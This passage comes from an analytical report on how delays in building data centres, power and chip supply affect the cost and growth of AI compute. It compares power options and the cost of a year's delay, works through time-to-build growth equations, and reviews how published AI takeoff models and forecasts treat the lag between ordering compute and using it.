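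Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways to power an AI data center: a grid connection, an on-site gas plant, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. A facility with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 131 megawatts at its peak, or 1.31 kilowatts per chip. Each chip rents for about $2.40 an hour, so each kilowatt-hour supports at least $1.83 worth of compute.

Electricity costs far less than the compute it powers is worth. In West Texas, the cheaper solar design delivered electricity for 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 22 cents more than Houston's 5.5 cents. Each kilowatt-hour yields compute worth $1.83, so the extra cost may be worthwhile if solar lets a company start a year or two sooner.

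To compare the options, Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the compute lost during construction to the cost of the power:

speed-adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (capital costs + operating costs + value of lost compute) ÷ electricity delivered

The paper discounts every term to its present value. The grid was generally the cheapest option before this adjustment, but the cheaper solar design came first in 85% of US locations afterward. This is because the paper assumes that this solar design takes two years to build, a gas plant takes four, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five, depending on the state.

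Solar's lead depends heavily on those assumptions. When Newkirk and colleagues reduced the time for gas to three years, solar's share fell to about 55% of locations and gas came first in 35%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a US developer can get on-site power in one to two years, so solar might have no speed advantage. The grid times Newkirk and colleagues used are also uncertain. They come from records of how long new power plants wait to connect, and data centers may wait more or less time. Newkirk and colleagues' evidence for the value of speed is much stronger than their evidence for solar.

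Phillips-Robins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life. In the model, opening a year late costs the owner $543 million, compared with $441 million for doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site and $338 million for losing typical state tax breaks. The price of electricity has such a small effect because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in their main case.

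### One year's delay at a gigawatt site

Suppose a one-gigawatt site opens a year late. At 1.31 kilowatts each, it could have run about 763,000 H100 chips:

763,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $16 billion

By this method, the delay costs $16 billion. Multiplying the Carnegie figure by ten gives only $5.4 billion, even though Carnegie's model assumes higher revenue of nearly $24 billion a year for a gigawatt of newer chips.

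The results differ because Newkirk and colleagues assume the company already has the idle chips and could have rented them out, while the Carnegie model delays most of the spending and the revenue by a year. The loss in the Carnegie model is about what an investor with a discount rate just under 6% would lose by receiving $10 billion a year late. The lower figure suits a company that can postpone its chip purchases, and the higher one suits a company whose chips have already arrived or that expects to permanently lose customers to a faster competitor.

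Suppose the owner can avoid the delay with temporary gas turbines. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of the turbines adds $168 million to the cost of a 100-megawatt site, and doubling the price of the gas adds another $20 million. This implies that the turbines and fuel cost roughly $190 million at the original prices, or $1.9 billion for a gigawatt. Even with the lower estimate of the delay's cost, the owner would gain about $3.5 billion after paying for the turbines and fuel. The real gain would probably be smaller, because generating a whole gigawatt on site is harder than scaling up the 100-megawatt figures implies.

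Paying for expensive power permanently is not worth it to avoid a one-year wait for the grid. At 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5.5, a gigawatt site running at full power would pay about $1.9 billion more each year. Over 25 years, at the 7% discount rate that Newkirk and colleagues use, the present value of that extra cost is about $22 billion, more than even the higher estimate of what gaining a year is worth. Newkirk and colleagues likewise find that the grid is cheaper than solar in East Texas, even though the grid takes three years and solar takes two. A developer facing a one-year wait is therefore better off paying for temporary power and switching to the grid when it arrives, as most operators plan to do.

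The case for solar depends on the price of compute. In the median US location, solar is worth its extra cost over the grid only if the chips earn at least $1.61 an hour, about a third below the $2.40 Newkirk and colleagues assumed.

### Chips without power and buildings without chips

A site loses money whenever one part is ready before the others, and idle chips cost much more than an idle building. Epoch AI's purchase prices and yearly ownership rates, given earlier, allow a comparison for one gigawatt:

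- Chips waiting for power: 24% × $26 billion = $6.2 billion a year, or about $520 million a month
- A powered building waiting for chips: 13% × $12 billion = $1.6 billion a year, or about $130 million a month

A chip in a warehouse loses value almost as fast as one in use, because newer chips do more calculation for the same electricity. An owner who pays for both the chips and the building should therefore try to finish the building before the chips arrive. If a late building costs $520 million a month and an early one costs $130 million a month, then under the ordering rule used earlier for compute, the owner should plan for an 80% chance that the building is ready when the chips arrive.

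Buyers have mostly avoided paying for chips they can't yet use, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this may change as companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates. Staged deliveries limit the cost of a delay. If a hall isn't ready for one of Anthropic's batches of racks, for example, a little over $2 billion of equipment sits idle, at a cost of roughly $43 million a month.

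Leases divide these costs between companies. Under a building lease, a tenant whose chips are late still owes rent on the finished building. If the building is late, the developer collects no rent, and whoever has already paid for the chips bears the larger cost of the idle chips.

A company with many data centers can move chips it can't use at one site to another. Others would have to rent space, but only 1.4% of the capacity in the main data center markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported in Vincent (2026). Companies whose own buildings aren't ready can also rent chips that are already running. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for 110,000 chips at Colossus 2. SynMax interprets the deal as a hedge against delays at Google's own sites. The price comes to about $11.50 per chip per hour, more than twice what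 Anthropic pays under its first SpaceX lease, though Google may be getting newer chips.

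## The mathematics of delayed compute growth

Economists have studied the wait between an investment and its first output since the 1930s, under the name "time to build". Ordinary factories take about as long to build as data centers. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025) cites data on US firms that took an average of two years to install a facility. The delay matters more for compute because compute grows much faster. A two-year delay leaves a company's capital about 6% smaller than it would otherwise be if the capital grows 3% a year, and at one-ninth of that size if it triples every year.

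### Orders and deliveries

Let K(t) be online capacity at time t, O(t) the amount of compute ordered per year, and L the delay in years between an order and running compute. Owners retire a fraction δ of their running compute each year. The yearly change in online capacity, K'(t), is then

K'(t) = O(t − L) − δK(t)

This is close to the equation that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki used to explain business cycles, best known from Kalecki (1935), *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*. In an earlier version, reprinted in his *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy* (1971), equipment deliveries equal the orders placed one construction period before, and the stock of equipment grows by deliveries minus retirement. Kalecki treated retirement as constant, which was reasonable for machines that lasted 15 to 30 years. Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner, so making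 retirement proportional to the stock fits better. New chips would then be as likely to be retired as old ones, which is unrealistic.

Kalecki also worked out that equipment production lags orders by about half the construction period. If that holds for data centers, this year's construction spending reflects decisions made about half a construction period ago, while running compute reflects decisions made a full period ago.

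If orders grow by a factor of G every year and take L years to arrive, compute also grows by a factor of G every year. But it is always G^L times smaller than it would be if orders arrived immediately, whatever the retirement rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. With a two-year delay, growth at these three rates would make compute about 6, 9 and 16 times smaller, respectively.

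That calculation takes the orders as given. A buyer who knows about the delay will order more.

### What buyers expect

Suppose a company wants compute in proportion to its revenue R(t), with k units of compute for each dollar. An order placed today arrives in L years, so the company has to guess what revenue will be by then. It could follow any of these rules:

- Current revenue: order enough to bring compute to k × R(t)
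- Extrapolation: order enough for k × R(t) × G(t)^L, where G(t) is the current yearly growth factor
- Correct forecast: order enough for k × R(t + L)

The table shows the company's compute two years after a possible change in revenue growth, as a multiple of the compute it wants by then. The delay is two years, and revenue had been tripling annually before the change.

| Rule | Revenue keeps tripling | Growth slows to 1.5-fold | Growth rises to sixfold |
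|---|---|---|---|
| Current revenue | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Extrapolation | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Correct forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A company that orders compute based only on current revenue ends up with a ninth of the compute it wants. If it forecasts correctly, the delay doesn't affect its compute, because it orders two years earlier. If it extrapolates current growth, it has the wrong amount of compute only when growth changes, and the error lasts until orders placed after the change begin to arrive.

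In a takeoff, however, growth keeps changing in the same direction. Let g be the continuous growth rate (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor), and suppose it rises by h each year. A buyer who extrapolates always has too little compute, by a factor of

e^(hL² ÷ 2)

For example, annual growth might rise from threefold to 3.7-fold after one year and 4.5-fold after two, which makes h equal to 0.2. A two-year delay then leaves compute 33% below what the buyer wants, and a one-year delay leaves it about 10% below. The shortage is somewhat worse in practice because a company measures growth over past months and so learns of an acceleration late.

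Time-to-build theories differ on this point. Kalecki's businesses judge the profitability of new equipment by the current profitability of their existing equipment, which is roughly the current-revenue rule. The best-known modern time-to-build theory, *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Kydland and Prescott, 1982), models the postwar US economy with new capital that takes more than one period to build. People in the model are forward-looking, as Kydland stressed in his Nobel lecture, *Quantitative Aggregate Theory* (2004). They can't foresee random shocks, but they know how long construction takes and plan for it.

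Prescott and Kydland found that their model fitted the data surprisingly well. Altug (1985), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence*, estimated a very similar model, but it left much of the variation in investment in buildings and equipment unexplained. Those two series matter most for data centers, so the original model's good fit is weak support for assuming good forecasts here. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 outgrew the range the company had planned for, which also counts against that assumption.

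A takeoff model therefore has to specify both the delay and the forecasting rule. Adding a two-year delay changes almost nothing if investors foresee the future, but it cuts compute ninefold if they base orders on current revenue. Only data from a period when growth changes can show which rule is right, because under steady growth a company that follows current revenue but wants nine times as much compute per dollar of revenue places the same orders as one that forecasts correctly.

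### When compute pays for more compute

So far revenue has come from outside the model. In fact AI companies earn it by running compute, and they spend part of it on more compute. Suppose that each unit of running compute pays for a new units per year, which arrive L years later. Without retirement,

K'(t) = aK(t − L)

Here a is the yearly revenue from one unit of compute, times the share of revenue spent on new compute, divided by the price of a unit. To find the growth rate, suppose K(t) grows as e^(zt), where z is the continuous growth rate. Substituting this into the equation gives

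z = a × e^(−zL)

Multiplying both sides by L × e^(zL) gives zL × e^(zL) = aL. The Lambert function W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x, so zL = W(aL), and

z = W(aL) ÷ L

Compute grows by a factor of e^z each year. For a = 2 per year:

| Delay L (years) | z | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 7.4-fold | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 3.1-fold | 7 months |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
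| 2 | 0.60 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.6-fold | 17 months |

When revenue came from outside the loop, the delay reduced the amount of compute but not its growth rate. In this loop, the delay also lowers the growth rate, because compute that arrives late starts generating revenue late. The first six months of delay cause most of that reduction in growth.

More money raises growth much less when the delay is long. With a two-year delay, doubling a from 2 to 4 raises growth from 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold a year. Without a delay, the same doubling would raise it from 7.4-fold to 55-fold. Cutting the delay from two years to one while keeping a at 2 gives 2.3-fold growth, so a company in this position would grow slightly faster by halving its delay than by doubling its budget.

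Setting a to 2 is generous if revenue is the only source of money. Dylan Patel's highest figure for Anthropic was $50 billion of revenue per gigawatt, and a gigawatt costs about $44 billion to build. Even if the company spent all its revenue on new compute, a would be only about 1.1, and with a two-year delay compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year. Actual growth is much faster. To triple its compute every year with a two-year delay, a company has to order almost ten times its running compute each year. Most of the money has to come from loans, shareholders or older businesses.

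Correct forecasts would remove the delay from this loop too, but only if someone paid for the orders. If lenders financed all the compute that future revenue would justify, the equation would become K'(t) = aK(t), and growth would return to 7.4-fold a year. With a two-year delay, though, the company's orders would be 55 times what its current revenue could pay for, before any interest. Lenders seem very unlikely to agree to that. The delay therefore slows growth even when everyone forecasts well, and the size of the slowdown depends on how much lenders will finance beyond what current revenue can pay for.

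Retirement is easy to add. The general solution in *Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems* (2014) covers equations that include the current stock as well as the delayed one. Applied here, it gives

z = W(aL × e^(δL)) ÷ L − δ

If owners retire 20% of their compute each year, a = 2 and a two-year delay give 1.7-fold growth instead of 1.8-fold.

The loop also has oscillating solutions. A burst of orders in one year leads to a burst of openings two years later, and the revenue pays for another burst of orders. With a = 2 and a two-year delay, the longest-lasting oscillation repeats about every 2.7 years, and its size shrinks by half relative to the trend each year. In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, Bambi (2008) proved that a full growth model similarly approaches its steady path through oscillations.

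Fabbri and colleagues call z the maximal attainable growth rate, because spending money on anything other than new capital slows growth. They also use z to discount capital still in the pipeline, so capital due in T years is worth e^(−zT) times as much as capital already running. At z = 0.60, racks due in one year are worth 55% as much as running ones, and racks due in two years are worth 30%. Adding a company's pipeline to its running compute at full value therefore overstates its position considerably.

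The weakest assumption in the loop is that *a* stays constant, which means the thousandth data center earns as much as the first. Kalecki assumed that orders fall as equipment accumulates relative to profits. Deliveries continue for a full construction period after orders peak, so firms in his model build too much, cut back too far and start again. But he also assumed an economy with no long-run growth, so his model describes compute poorly so far, though it may better describe a future downturn.

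### Why a fixed delay rules out infinity

Some models of AI progress reach infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects that to happen, but modelers can use the date to estimate roughly when growth would become extreme. With a fixed delay, the hardware loop cannot reach infinity at a finite date.

Suppose large amounts of compute are disproportionately valuable, so that orders rise with K^1.5. Without a delay,

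K'(t) = 2K(t)^1.5

If K starts at 1, the solution is K(t) = 1 ÷ (1 − t)², which becomes infinite after one year. Suppose instead that there is a one-year delay and that K was 1 throughout the year before the start. Everything that arrives in the first year was ordered before the start and arrives at a rate of 2 units a year, so K reaches 3 at the end of that year. It reaches about 9 after two years and 34 after three. Growth keeps accelerating, but K is always finite.

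*Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) describes this general argument as the method of steps, which solves a delay equation one period of length L at a time. Deliveries in each period depend only on orders from the previous one. Finite orders in one period therefore produce a finite amount of compute in the next, which in turn produces finite orders. This holds no matter how strongly orders respond to compute, as long as the delay doesn't shrink toward zero.

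### Software gains on installed chips

Better software doesn't have to wait for a delivery. Let A be software quality and E the effective amount of research labor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra labor helps. If AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. E then rises in proportion to A, and

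dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. A reaches infinity at a finite date if λ is greater than β. The central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes the exponent 1.39. On these numbers, software quality has to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate is ten times higher.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimates for illustration. If software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after about 17 months. Chips ordered on the first day with a two-year delay would arrive about seven months too late to have any effect. The limit on the hardware loop doesn't apply to software, because each improvement takes effect on chips that are already running.

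Software also has a delay, however, because developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed deployment delay also prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date in their models.

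Growth with a deployment delay is still extremely fast. With the estimates above, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 2.1 deployment delays. If deployment takes three months, a system that has improved a thousandfold would reach about a millionfold improvement over its starting point a little over six months later. Ord points out that economists' usual equation, in which progress depends on a power of A, can't produce this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. He expects such a period to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

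The hardware delay matters again if research needs more compute for experiments as well as better software. The equation for dA/dt leaves out this need for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the objection that compute would limit research at length and finds it unconvincing, but Forethought presents the paper as a rough note, with less confidence than usual.

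### Spreading the delay over several stages

A single fixed delay is too simple. Kalecki admitted this about his own construction period, and data centers open in stages. *Distributed Delay Systems with Oscillations in the Time Histories* (2025) recounts that later economists argued that nobody could estimate one precise investment delay and that a range of delays would be more realistic.

The usual method sends each order through n stages, such as manufacturing, delivery and installation, that each last L ÷ n years on average. An order leaves each stage at random, so some orders get through quickly and others take much longer than L. The growth rate now satisfies

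z = a ÷ (1 + zL ÷ n)^n

As n increases, this approaches the formula for a fixed delay. The method is popular partly because it turns a delay equation into a set of ordinary differential equations, which are easier to solve. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) applies the method, with one and two stages, to a growth model derived from Kalecki's.

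All the cases below have a = 2 and an average delay of two years. The last column shows what could happen if orders rose more than in proportion to compute, as in the K^1.5 example.

| Shape of the delay | Yearly growth | Orders that arrive within a year | Infinity possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 2.2-fold | 39% | Yes |
| Two stages | 2.0-fold | 26% | Yes |
| Four stages | 1.9-fold | 14% | Yes |
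| Fixed year, then one stage | 1.9-fold | None | No |
| Exactly two years | 1.8-fold | None | No |

For a given average delay, compute grows more slowly if the delay is fixed than if it varies. Compute that arrives early starts earning revenue for more compute sooner, and in a growing system this gain outweighs the loss from compute that arrives late.

The one-stage version is convenient but badly wrong about the first few months. With an average delay of two years, it implies that 12% of orders are running within three months, which is impossible for new sites. Using four stages reduces that share to 0.2%.

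In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu used the one-stage version to check their forecasts of economic growth after full automation. They found that investment delays would reduce the growth rate to about 62% of its undelayed value when aL = 1, and they judged this reduction small enough to ignore given their other uncertainties. A fixed delay gives 57% in the same case, so the shape of the delay hardly matters there. The size of aL matters much more. At a = 2 and L = 2, the one-stage version cuts the growth rate to 39% of its undelayed value, and yearly growth falls from 7.4-fold to 2.2-fold, which is too large a reduction to ignore when forecasting compute a few years ahead.

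Spreading out the delay can also let growth reach infinity at a finite date, as *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) shows. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) gives conditions under which this does or doesn't happen. In the staged model, it happens because a tiny fraction of orders arrive almost at once. A modeler who replaces a fixed wait with stages for convenience may therefore reintroduce infinite growth that the real delay would prevent. Keeping a minimum wait and spreading only the rest avoids this problem and probably describes data centers best. In the example above, a fixed year followed by one stage gives almost the same growth as four stages.

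### A delay that lengthens with scale

Larger projects may also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the delay:

L(K) = L₀ + log₁₀(K ÷ K₀)

where L₀ is the delay at the starting amount of compute, K₀. If orders grow at a continuous rate g, compute then grows at the lower rate

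g ÷ (1 + g ÷ ln 10)

because every tenfold increase takes a year more than it otherwise would. Orders that triple annually produce compute that grows only 2.1-fold a year.

Epoch AI applied its estimate to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer delays to postpone this to about 2035. The formula above gives a postponement of only about 1.8 years, because growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases.

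The difference seems to come from how the delays combine. Epoch AI assumes that they accumulate, and argues that investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next. But in 2026, banks and Blackstone committed $63 billion for Anthropic's next chips without waiting, less than three months after installation of the previous program's racks began. When orders overlap like this, the shorter postponement is more accurate. That estimate could become too optimistic if a disappointing year made investors cautious again.

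The formula also treats size itself as the cause of the delay. Ten developers can build ten one-gigawatt sites at the same time, and SynMax found that large US sites took no longer to build than small ones. The delay grows mainly when demand exceeds what existing factories and power plants can supply and suppliers have to build new ones. If suppliers expand early enough, a tenfold increase might add very little delay, and Epoch AI itself considers a smaller effect plausible.

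### Paying more to expand faster

Economists often leave out the delay and assume instead that fast expansion costs more. Let p be the normal price of a unit of compute, g the growth rate of compute and b a constant that measures how steeply the price rises:

price per unit = p × (1 + bg)

A buyer who can afford a units per year at the normal price, for each unit already running, then grows at the rate that satisfies

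g × (1 + bg) = a

With b = L, this equals the growth rate of the one-stage delay. For a = 2 and b = 2, compute grows 2.2-fold a year and costs about 2.6 times the normal price. A modeler can't tell from steady growth alone whether the buyer is waiting for compute or paying more than the normal price for it.

The two assumptions predict different responses to an unexpected change in revenue. If revenue suddenly doubles, a buyer who faces only rising costs can get more compute the same day by paying a higher price. Under a fixed delay, extra spending adds no compute until L years have passed. Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's chips, at more than twice the normal yearly cost per gigawatt, fits the rising-cost assumption well, but it added nothing to the world's total compute. Rising costs are therefore a reasonable way to model one company that can outbid others for existing chips, but a model of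 the world's compute needs an actual delay.

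## How forecasts and takeoff models treat the delay

Most published forecasts of AI progress leave out the wait between ordering compute and using it. An exception is a September 2025 Epoch AI essay by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, the source of the previous section's rule that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the delay. They expected these longer delays to slow the growth of compute.

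### A year for every tenfold increase

Edelman and Ho start the clock when a company plans a new AI model and stop it when the company releases the model, so their lead times include training as well as construction. A small project can rent chips almost immediately. Larger projects depend on slower suppliers:

| What limits the company | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
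| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A straight line through the midpoints of these ranges rises by about one year per tenfold increase. Leaving out the new chip factory reduces this to about nine months, so the one-year figure depends heavily on a level of investment that no AI developer had reached at the time.

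They valued OpenAI's compute at a little over $15 billion in 2025 and postponed the trillion-dollar mark from about 2030 to about 2035. As the previous section showed, the rule adds only 1.8 years if orders overlap, which gives about 2033 at the latest. The other two years must come from delays that accumulate.

If OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time, which was its yearly growth, and finishes each expansion before starting the next, it needs about five expansions to reach $1 trillion. The first takes 0.34 years longer than it would have at today's lead times, the second 0.68 years longer, and the fifth 1.71 years longer. Together the five expansions take an extra 5.1 years, which moves the date of reaching $1 trillion from 2030 to 2035. In Edelman and Ho's own example, however, investors pause only after each tenfold increase, so the extra waits are one year and then 1.8 years, or 2.8 years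 in total.

The essay also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. Near the end, Edelman and Ho write that lead times might plausibly grow by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although they use a year everywhere else. The table shows how many years each version adds to OpenAI's path to $1 trillion.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Orders overlap | Pause after each tenfold increase | Pause after each 2.2-fold increase |
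|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 8 months | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 months | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Their forecast of 2035 therefore needs both the largest effect and the most frequent pauses.

It also depends on a low starting point. The $15 billion is close to what OpenAI spent on compute in a year, which is much less than it cost to build that compute. At Epoch AI's construction costs, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost between $57 billion and $84 billion, depending on how OpenAI measures power. From there, even with a pause after each 2.2-fold increase, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar fleet between about 2031 and 2033.

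Edelman and Ho expect investors to pause because the returns are so uncertain. They point to Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, which investors and chip makers met with disbelief. Far smaller sums have been easier to raise. Epoch AI later found that Anthropic's lenders committed much of their money before the company's revenue jumped.

Edelman and Ho raise some of these doubts themselves. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if benchmarks became better at predicting economic value. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government willing to spend heavily could shorten construction. But they leave out some possible bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train enough construction workers. They are confident that lead times will lengthen but much less sure by what amount.

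The slowdown they describe applies to a company's total compute. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company used a larger share of its chips for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and training grows fivefold, that share reaches 50% after about two years.

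### Spending since the forecast

Spending on compute has sped up since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that it was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Threefold growth counts against the forecast but is weak evidence about lead times. Even if delays accumulate, Edelman and Ho's rule predicts only a small slowdown in the first year, from 2.2-fold growth to about 1.8-fold, and threefold is well above both. Money and demand evidently grew faster than Edelman and Ho expected, and nobody knows how fast compute would have grown if lead times had stayed the same. Much of the compute that ran in 2026 also came from orders placed before they made the forecast.

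Spending is a poor measure of capacity when prices change. Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), and about half of the third-quarter bill was for expensive short-term compute. If that half cost twice the normal price, the same capacity would have cost about $7.4 billion at normal prices instead of $9.9 billion. Anthropic's compute would have grown by about a third in the quarter, while its spending grew by 77%. The same adjustment matters less over three years, lowering estimated growth from about 4.3-fold to 3.9-fold a year.

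The leading developers can also grow by taking over compute that others would have used. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If the five leading developers started with 40% of a world total growing at that rate, they could triple their compute every year for about five years, or quadruple it every year for about two, before they had all of it.

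World chip sales would make a better test, because one company can't raise them by outbidding another. If Edelman and Ho are right, growth in sales should fall well below 2.5-fold once further growth depends on new chip factories. Dylan Patel's forecast offers some support for this. He expects yearly additions to grow by 67% in 2027 and by about 35% in 2029, but he measures them in gigawatts, and computing capacity would grow faster than that because newer chips do more work per watt.

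### How takeoff models get their compute

A takeoff model can set compute in advance, let spending buy it immediately, or include a delay between spending and delivery. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model use the first two methods, and so does newer work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would delay more capable AI agents. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of model to study limits on a single developer.

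| Model | Source of compute | Wait between spending and compute | Effect of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Assumed growth in spending, which later speeds up | None in the equation for training compute | Indirect, through economic output |
| GATE | Whatever investment is optimal | No explicit construction time | Economic output pays for more compute |
| AI Futures Model | A schedule set in advance | Only what the schedule implies | None |
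| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's own projection to 2030 | Only what the projection implies | None |
| Gan, both papers | Doubles every six months | None | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Economic output, or one company's revenue | None | Pays for more compute |

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending starts to grow faster once AI becomes impressive enough to attract much more investment, and the money buys compute in the same year. Most of that money would actually pay for data centers that open one to three years later, so the model probably starts the hardware boom too early by about as long.

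GATE shows more clearly what can go wrong when a model leaves out construction time. Edelman and Ho report that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately is optimal in GATE, a result they call dubious. If all of that money went into data centers at $44 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 570 gigawatts, which the world would need 19 years to add at the rate Dylan Patel gives for 2026. Edelman and Ho note that GATE doesn't explicitly model steps that must happen in sequence, and they think longer lead times should lower its predictions of economic growth.

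A fixed schedule for new computing capacity, as in the AI Futures Model, can account for the delay quite well if its designers base it on what companies have already ordered. But the schedule stays the same whether a simulated company earns ten times the expected revenue or none. When self-improvement stalls in one of these simulations because compute has run short, the schedule determines how soon it can resume.

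Whitfill and colleagues also use a schedule, but their forecast depends on it much more. They forecast the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human needs, that an agent completes half the time. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute:

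dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is the previous section's equation for software quality, except that E is now the compute used for experiments instead of research labor. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ ÷ β times as fast. If companies also keep training and experiments in fixed proportion, everything on which the time horizon depends grows in step with research compute:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

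The constant c comes from past data. If compute grows at half its previous rate, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and about 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each company had used its training compute. But the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

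In OpenAI's projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. They reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that new compute improves AI immediately, although they acknowledge that training alone takes time. In their model, a company that receives all its compute a year late also reaches every capability a year late. Lead times that lengthen as compute grows would delay progress further. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a year of delay, threefold yearly growth falls to 2.1-fold, as calculated in the previous section, and the time horizon would then double about every ten months.

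All of this assumes that compute limits AI research more than labor does. That assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

### Compute that is already on order

A model of a short takeoff may be able to use a fixed schedule of chip deliveries and leave out the effect of revenue on supply. If AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts within a year or two, nearly all the chips it uses will have been ordered before the takeoff began. Revenue earned during the takeoff can pay for more chips, but they will arrive too late to affect it. The forecaster would then need a good estimate of the chips already on order.

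Anthropic's contracts fit this description. Its annualized revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If it responds by ordering capacity at new sites, that capacity will probably start running between late 2027 and late 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that Anthropic expected to pay about $45.8 billion under its firmer long-term contracts in the year to September 2027. It had another $213.8 billion of commitments that either side might still get out of, or that depended on someone else's financing, buildings or approvals, but only $4.3 billion of that fell due in the same year. Apart from the SpaceX lease, most of Anthropic's compute for the coming year therefore seems fixed, while much of its later compute can still change.

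Gan's equations make it possible to estimate how much new orders matter. Capability F rises from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human experts in every field:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(research compute)

The term φ(F) is the research productivity of AI with capability F, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff. Gan chose the numbers so that the takeoff lasts 18 months, an estimate from the AI Futures Project's 2026 work on pacing AI. Compute grows eightfold in that time. If compute stayed at its initial level, the same equation would give a takeoff of about 32 months.

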